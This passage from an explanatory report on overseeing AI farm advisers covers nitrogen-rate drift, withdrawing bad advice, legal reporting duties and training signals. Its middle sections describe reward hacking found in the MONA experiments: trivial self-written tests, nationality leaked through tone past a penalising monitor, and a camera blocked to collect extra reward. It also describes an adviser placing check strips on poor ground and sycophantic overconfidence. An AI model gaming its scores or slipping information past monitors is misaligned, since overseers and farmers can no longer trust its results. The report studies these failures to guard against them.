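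The trend may not hold everywhere, since the highest-yielding rate didn't change significantly in Ohio's trials. Ohio State University Extension's *Nitrogen rate to optimize corn yield* suggests that newer hybrids use nitrogen more efficiently, and reports that yields without fertiliser rose by half a bushel a year.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Baum and colleagues tracked the most profitable rate, and the gap between that and the highest-yielding rate shrank by 79% over their 30 years. On the example curve the gap is 22 pounds, so closing 79% of it would raise the most profitable rate by about 17 pounds even if the highest-yielding rate stayed the same. That is only about a quarter of the 72 pounds in the Midwestern trend, so most of the disagreement remains. An operator that added 2.4 pounds a year to its advice in Ohio could create an error instead of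 correcting one.

The best nitrogen rate for a single field changes even more. In Purdue University's *Addressing nitrogen fertilizer uncertainties in corn production* (2026), Palmero says the nitrogen target is constantly changing within the same field, and the agronomist Ignacio Ciampitti adds that a farmer's actions this year can change how the ground responds next year. A field's best rate from two seasons ago is therefore a poor standard for judging this year's recommendation.

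Language models can also repeat outdated advice, because it stays in the text they learn from. Roepke reports that Iowa State recommended 1.2 pounds of nitrogen per bushel 30 years ago and 1 pound 20 years ago, and that many Iowa farmers now aim for 0.7 or less. For a 218-bushel crop, those figures give 262, 218 and 153 pounds. A model trained on bulletins from all three periods could produce any of these amounts.

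When results get worse, the overseer needs to know whether the software or the farms have changed. Asking the adviser the same few hundred saved questions every week helps to show which. If its answers shift, the cause is probably an update, perhaps one the model's supplier didn't announce. If its answers stay the same while the check strips show growing losses, conditions on the farms have probably changed.

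Price changes are the only kind of drift that the operator can simply look up every day. Pollution is easier to overlook. Over the same 30 years, the gap between the most profitable nitrogen rate and the rate that is best after counting the cost of nitrogen losses grew by 34%, so advice that stayed equally good for farmers became worse for everyone else.

### Withdrawing advice

Withdrawing bad advice begins with finding out who received it. An AI service with a proper log can do that in minutes, but only if somebody knows which service gave the advice. According to the AI Incident Database, nobody has publicly confirmed which product or model gave Wu his recipe. Other sesame growers therefore could not tell whether the apps on their own phones might recommend the same mixture, and no outsider could check whether the service Wu used still recommended it.

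The later in the season the operator finds an error, the fewer acres it can still correct. In Iowa's 2025 trials, farmers applied the nitrogen in autumn in 44% of cases, in spring before planting in 13%, and during the growing season in 43%, according to Iowa Corn. Suppose farmers on the 20,000 acres do the same, and in late May the operator discovers that its rates are 30 pounds per acre too high. On 11,400 acres, the surplus is already in the ground and can't be removed, so about $139,000 is lost. The other 8,600 acres can still get the right rate, which saves $104,000.

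If the recommended rates were 30 pounds an acre too low, farmers would gain little by adding more nitrogen, because it would recover the $12.15 an acre but another pass across the field costs about $11.50. If the rates were 60 pounds too low, adding the missing nitrogen would gain farmers about $37 an acre after paying for the pass, so telling them would be urgent.

Withdrawing herbicide advice can only help farmers who haven't sprayed yet. The operator should phone or text them the same day, since some won't open the app and see a notice there, and ask them to warn neighbours who may have heard the advice second-hand. Farmers who have already sown seed or ploughed can't correct it until next year.

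The message should include the corrected figure. A farmer who hears only that the recommended rate was too high may cut it by 90 pounds instead of 30, ending up 60 pounds short and losing $48.60 an acre, four times what the original error would have cost. The operator should also ask what farmers have already applied so it can work out the damage.

Next, the operator has to recheck its earlier results. Suppose check strips showed an average gain of $2 an acre, and the operator later finds a bug that ignored last year's soybeans in a fifth of the fields. If those fields lost an average of $20 an acre, the rest must have gained $7.50. The corrected version may therefore be much better than the original result suggested, but the $7.50 was calculated after the fact and needs another season to confirm it. The operator has to identify the affected fields from the data farmers entered, never from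 how badly the fields did. It should also correct any public claims based on the old result and refit any early measure built on those seasons, and it may have to retrain the model.

People can keep following advice after it is withdrawn, as they have with the yield-goal rule. An AI service can stop giving a recommendation overnight, but a farmer who has followed it for three years may still have it written in a notebook.

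### What the law requires

American drug companies have to report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days of learning of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* covers adverse events associated with the use of a drug, so a company can't wait for proof that the drug caused them.

Pesticide makers have a similar duty under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information*, which requires them to send new information about harmful effects to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), often within 30 days. The duty generally continues for five years after a company gives up a product's registration. A company counts as knowing something as soon as a relevant employee or agent knows it. The EPA also considers reports from anyone else when it evaluates a product's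 safety.

If Wu had been farming in the United States, the herbicide's manufacturer might have had to report the loss of his sesame, but the reporting rules place no duty on the company behind the chatbot. American law also forbids using a pesticide in a way that its label doesn't allow, so a farmer who sprayed according to a chatbot's off-label recipe would be the one breaking the law.

Reporting rules of this kind would help with crop deaths if governments extended them to AI advisers, but they would not help with the $12.15 error, because no farmer would notice it. Drug regulators face the same limit. Doctors readily report a rare and striking reaction, but detecting a small increase in a common problem, such as heart attacks, usually requires a comparison group.

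California comes closest to regulating the advice itself. Section 12001 of the California Food and Agricultural Code bars anyone from acting as an agricultural pest control adviser without a licence, and O*NET OnLine's *License* describes the category as including any person "who offers a recommendation on any agricultural pest control". A chatbot that recommends a spray seems to fit that description. But the law was written with people in mind, neither the ban nor the definition mentions software, and it's unclear whether a court would apply them to a company that runs a chatbot. Growers making decisions about their own land are exempt from licensing, and a company could argue that its chatbot only helps them decide. These rules don't cover fertiliser rates.

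The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties, including the reporting of serious incidents, for systems it classes as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) lists eight areas of use that can make a system high-risk, including education, policing and employment but not farming. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, that needs an independent safety assessment.

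The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this second test to farms. AI that decides where a machine sprays chemicals may count as a safety component, because it could endanger people nearby. AI in a drone or robot that forecasts yields or optimises irrigation normally doesn't. Purely financial loss doesn't count as endangerment, so nitrogen advice is excluded however many acres it covers. Wu's recipe would probably be excluded too, because it came from a separate chatbot, not the drone. The final examples could differ, since the Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. For systems that do qualify, incident reporting starts only on 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Latvijas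 Banka, the Latvian central bank.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, explicitly including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A farmer injured by a bad spraying recommendation could claim under it. However, it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, which would cover nearly any commercial crop, so a farmer who lost only his sesame would have to rely on his contract or on national law. Some of the directive's other provisions would suit farm advice well. Courts can order a company to disclose its evidence, and they must presume a defect or its causal link to the damage when proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer also stays responsible for harm from a missing safety update.

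None of these rules requires the operator of a nitrogen adviser to keep a log, start small, leave check strips or tell farmers when its advice was wrong. A government that pays for an adviser can put those duties in the contract without waiting for legislation. India's government runs Bharat-VISTAAR itself, and could begin by choosing at random which districts get the next version first.

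## Training the AI before outcomes arrive

Withdrawing a bad recommendation doesn't change the model that produced it. A model that recommended too much nitrogen after soybeans may do the same after alfalfa next spring, unless its developers change what it learns from. In training, a model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and developers adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Harvests would be the natural source of scores, but they allow only one round of training a year, so developers turn to faster signals. Training on any of these can introduce faults into the model.

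| Training signal | When the score arrives | Fault it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | Minutes | Pleasing, overconfident answers |
| Simulated yield | Minutes to hours | Plans that exploit the simulator's errors |
| Expert judgement of the reasoning | Days | Advice that only looks right to experts |
| Real harvests | Months to years | Habits that suited one season or went along with good soil |

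### What each signal teaches

In April, an honest nitrogen recommendation might be 150 to 210 pounds, depending on the rain. A farmer who has to order fertiliser will probably rate an answer of exactly 178 higher, so a model trained on ratings learns to leave out the uncertainty. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models trained this way can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Asking for ratings after harvest would help only a little, because farmers still wouldn't notice surplus nitrogen.

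Using simulated yield as feedback steers a model towards plans that the simulator overrates, and what the model learns from one season can carry over to the next. Balasubramaniam and colleagues didn't retrain their language model, but one version of their system wrote rules after each simulated season and used them in later ones. One rule warned against sowing in mid-June in drought years. By the simulated seasons of 2017 and 2018, the system needed only one attempt to reach a good plan. A false rule would also carry over. The team reports no such case, but detecting one would take a field trial.

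Agronomists can score a recommendation within days and account for slow effects, for example by marking down a spraying plan that would breed resistant weeds over ten years. However, a model trained on their scores learns to recommend whatever convinces agronomists, including plans that rest on mistakes they share.

A model can learn something false even from real harvests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose farmers with good soil apply 210 pounds of nitrogen and harvest 230 bushels, while farmers with poor soil apply 170 and harvest 200. A model trained on their records will learn that 40 more pounds add 30 bushels. If both soils respond to nitrogen as the example curve does, the extra 40 pounds add only 2.4 bushels and the soil accounts for the rest.

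### Scoring the reasoning or the result

*Outcome supervision* scores an AI on how things turned out, and *process supervision* scores it on the steps that led to its answer. For nitrogen advice, the outcome is the field's profit. A process score would cover whether the adviser asked about last year's crop, used current prices and chose a rate that trials support.

The best argument for training on outcomes is that experts can be wrong for decades. In the 1980s, many agronomists would have approved every step of the yield-goal calculation that gives 222 pounds for a field that needs 178. A model trained on their approval would have learned the same rule. Training on outcomes can also reward good ideas that experts wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that learned by playing to win. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th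 move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game.

Unlike a win at Go, which is exactly what the developers wanted, a season's profit is only part of what an overseer wants. It leaves out nitrate in the groundwater and weeds that are becoming resistant, so training a model only on profit doesn't penalize it for recommendations that worsen either problem.

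The other argument for process supervision is that a single outcome is weak evidence. With the variation assumed earlier, a rate that is 30 pounds too high will beat the best rate in about 40% of comparisons between one pair of strips. If Iowa's recent swings are typical, the wrong rate would come out ahead in nearly three seasons out of ten even when results are averaged across thousands of fields, and a model retrained after one of those seasons would get worse.

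The better kind of supervision therefore depends on the advice. Agronomists know which herbicides kill sesame, so a model need not wait for a harvest to learn that from them. They are much less reliable on whether a field needs 178 pounds or 208, so trials with several rates are better for training a model on that question.

### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a form of process supervision meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were most worried about hacks that take several steps, where an early action makes it easier to get a high score later.

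An AI farm adviser could learn to make its recommendations look better than they are. Suppose it chooses where to leave the check strip in April, then earns a reward in October based on how much more profit its recommended rate made than the strip did. It could make almost any rate look good by putting the strip on poor ground.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developers train the model to choose each action so as to maximise

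reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term, so that the model maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future, made without seeing what it led to. Training then goes one action at a time:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a place for the check strip.
2. The overseer judges whether it will be useful later and gives it a score.
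3. The developers adjust the model to score better on that action alone.
4. The model takes its next action, and the score for that one never feeds back to the first.

With MONA, the October result can't reward the model for choosing poor ground in April, so the model gains nothing by seeking it out, even if the overseer doesn't know the ground is poor. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer thinks are sensible.

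### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same scores for both. In one experiment, a Google language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole task. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests, sometimes with the same answer for every test, and then code that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

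Another experiment used invented loan applications in which nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the rewritten applications almost never drew a penalty, yet the decisions still depended on nationality. In one example, the model described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and this tone carried the information to the second step. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

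The third was a simple grid game in which a program had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and collect a reward for both. The MONA version pushed in a single block, as intended. The team also added random errors to the approval. Accurate approval worked best, but even with large errors the team could find a planning horizon at which the program did well without cheating.

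That is encouraging for farm advice, since no agronomist's approval will be exact. But a mistake that all agronomists share won't cancel out over many examples, as random errors tend to.

The loan experiment also showed that the method can fail when approval is based on results. The team let a fixed copy of the model finish each application, then based approval on a score for the decision it reached. The model soon learned to slip nationality past the fixed copy, and the cheating came back. Basing approval on a farm's actual or simulated harvest carries a similar risk.

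### What MONA would and wouldn't fix on a farm

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think monitoring is enough for now and that MONA would reduce performance somewhat, since a model trained this way would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's. They designed it for future systems whose plans people can't follow. For farm advice, MONA's appeal is that the overseer can give approval in April, without waiting for the outcome.

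MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, and most nitrogen advice is a single step. If agronomists score exact figures higher, the model will learn to give them, whether or not they are right. The model will also learn the overseer's mistakes. Going from 178 to 208 pounds of nitrogen costs $18 and adds grain worth about $6. If the overseer believes the extra grain is worth $27, the model will learn to recommend 208 pounds.

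The overseer can learn from harvests without bringing the hacking back. In Iowa's trials, researchers assign nitrogen rates to plots at random, so the results show how maize responds to nitrogen without rewarding any particular recommendation. An overseer who studies them each winter can score recommendations more accurately the next spring. Nobody seems to have tested this on an AI farm adviser, but the case for it follows from the reason outcome-based approval failed.

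### When errors are small enough to fix later

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can then safely correct a model as they go, because although it may do badly when conditions change, retraining fixes it before the errors add up to much.

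Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the AI makes before its developers can learn from the first of them. The goal is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a model that does what its overseers intend, to the order of

ρ × k × √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision eventually becomes small. Christiano notes that this guarantee is meaningful only if ρk, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

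Suppose an adviser covers a million acres, divided into 12,500 fields of 80 acres, and spreads its recommendations evenly over 50 days in spring. A cap keeps each recommendation within 30 pounds of the best rate, so one recommendation can cost at most $12.15 an acre, or $972 a field, which is minor for almost any farm.

| When developers can correct an error | Recommendations made by then | Most that farmers can lose |
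|---|---|---|
| After a day | 250 | $243,000 |
| After a week | 1,750 | $1.7 million |
| After harvest | 12,500 | $12 million |
| After five harvests | 62,500 | $61 million |

The recommendations are equally minor in every row, and only the delay changes. Twelve million dollars is 1.4% of what these farmers earn after paying for nitrogen, so losing it won't ruin them. But it equals all the value that an adviser worth $12.15 an acre would add in a season, and one harvest seldom reveals an error of this size. Christiano's formula gives no protection here either, because with k at 12,500, ρk√T stays above the worst possible total loss until the service has run for 12,500 seasons.

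Some damage also remains after the model is corrected, because retraining can't remove nitrate from groundwater or make resistant weeds vulnerable again. Christiano accepts that a world of low-stakes decisions can still go badly wrong, because things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. Herbicide resistance fits that description, since no single field's spraying matters much and the feedback takes years.

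He also notes that the best decision may depend on facts nobody learns until years later. In that case, he suggests aiming to do as well in expectation as an aligned model would, given what is known at the time. This is close to this report's standard for a correct recommendation, and it requires somebody to estimate the expected outcomes.

### Why a season counts as one batch

Research on learning from delayed feedback gives tighter limits than Christiano's formula. It measures *regret*, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that a delay adds a set amount to the regret when results come from fixed odds, like repeated rolls of the same die, but multiplies the regret when conditions can change in any way, including the worst way for the learner.

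The fixed amount comes from the decisions the learner makes before the first results arrive, when it has no feedback to learn from. A pest adviser that serves 100 farmers a day and learns within a week whether the caterpillars died makes about 700 recommendations without feedback, while the nitrogen adviser makes 12,500.

For T decisions and a delay of τ decisions, *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the limits, leaving out constant factors, as

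fixed odds: √T + τ

worst case: √(τT)

After n seasons, the nitrogen adviser has made T = 12,500n recommendations, with a delay of about 12,500. The worst-case limit is then √(12,500 × 12,500n), or 12,500√n. Dividing by the number of recommendations gives an average of 1/√n, which is the same for an adviser with a hundred fields as for one with a million.

The table shows the limits on average regret, as a share of the most that one recommendation can lose.

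| Seasons | Results at once | Results after harvest, fixed odds | Results after harvest, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.3% | 11% | 33% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 4% | 20% |

These are ceilings, and a sensible adviser that starts from a regional rate should do far better. More importantly, the ceilings fall slowly when results come only after harvest. Joulani and colleagues describe a method for learning under delay that shows why. It runs many copies of the learner, and a copy that is waiting for a result can't make another decision. Here that would take 12,500 copies, each making one recommendation in spring and learning from one result in autumn.

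Real farming lies somewhere between the two cases. The weather isn't adversarial, but it affects thousands of fields at once, so their results aren't independent.

A large batch can still teach a lot if the operator plans for it. The adviser can't adjust halfway through the season, so any variety in its recommendations has to be there from the start. Suppose farmers agree to let a coin toss move each recommendation up or down by 10 pounds. This costs them $1.35 an acre if the original rates were right. If the rates were 30 pounds too high, the fields that the coin moved down will earn about $16 an acre more than the others. With 12,500 fields and a standard deviation of $100 an acre between them, chance differences between fields would blur that figure by less than $2. The season's weather could still shift it by much more, but better soil or keener farmers couldn't explain it. (Christiano's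 formal version also assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random.)

### Testing expert judgement with TASTE

If the AI is trained on approval instead of harvest results, someone has to check how good the approval is. AI safety research has a similar problem, because it can take years to learn whether a project was worth doing, and often nobody finds out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge research proposals as experienced researchers do.

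A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as that researcher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as that researcher in 60% of pairs.

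The models came out between about October 2025 and the summer of 2026, and apart from Fable 5, even the latest scored no better than guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

The human figure of 77% is less impressive than it looks. It applies only to pairs with a clear favourite, and before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely above chance. The figure also measures only agreement, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

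Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a discussion can fix. In 23%, they expected different things about factual matters, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs. This bias could do harm in farming. When Wu asked what to spray on his sesame, for example, a biased judge might have favored a proposal that named a spray, even though the best answer may have been to spray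 nothing.

A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection seems fair, since the schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. An agronomist with an hour and a soil map might do much better than one with ten minutes.

### From research proposals to fertiliser

*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests that AI judgement is weakest on whether an idea will succeed. Experts compared AI-written research proposals with real papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge swayed by presentation would therefore overrate them, and training on that judge's scores would make the overrating worse.

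*TasteVal* (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched human experts with less than half the computing power, although the margin is uncertain. This result contrasts with TASTE's. The tasks differ in several ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that feedback made the difference, but it is what one would expect if models are better at learning from results than at predicting them. A nitrogen adviser in April has to predict the results because the harvest is still months away.

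Much agronomic advice should be easier to judge than a research proposal. A herbicide label states which crops the product is safe for, and Digital Green's reviewers agreed on quantities more than 90% of the time. TASTE is probably too pessimistic about such facts. It is a better guide to questions such as whether to stop ploughing, where experts have to guess how far other people's trials apply to a particular field. Disagreements over those guesses resemble the disagreements over facts among the safety researchers.

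Agronomy also has finished trials with known results, which TASTE lacked. Before using anyone's approval to train an adviser, an overseer can test agronomists and language-model judges by showing them the information available in spring and asking which of two rates earned more. About 113 trials would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 60% and 77%, and Iowa alone had 420 in 2025. The trials should come from several seasons, so that a judge can't do well just by favouring high rates in a year when they happened to earn more.

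Suppose a judge picks the better of 178 and 208 pounds 60% of the time, which makes one of its answers about as informative as one pair of strips. A hundred pairs of strips would be far more informative, because much of their error averages out. Asking the same judge a hundred times would add very little, because it would mostly repeat the same mistakes, and a model trained on its answers would learn them.
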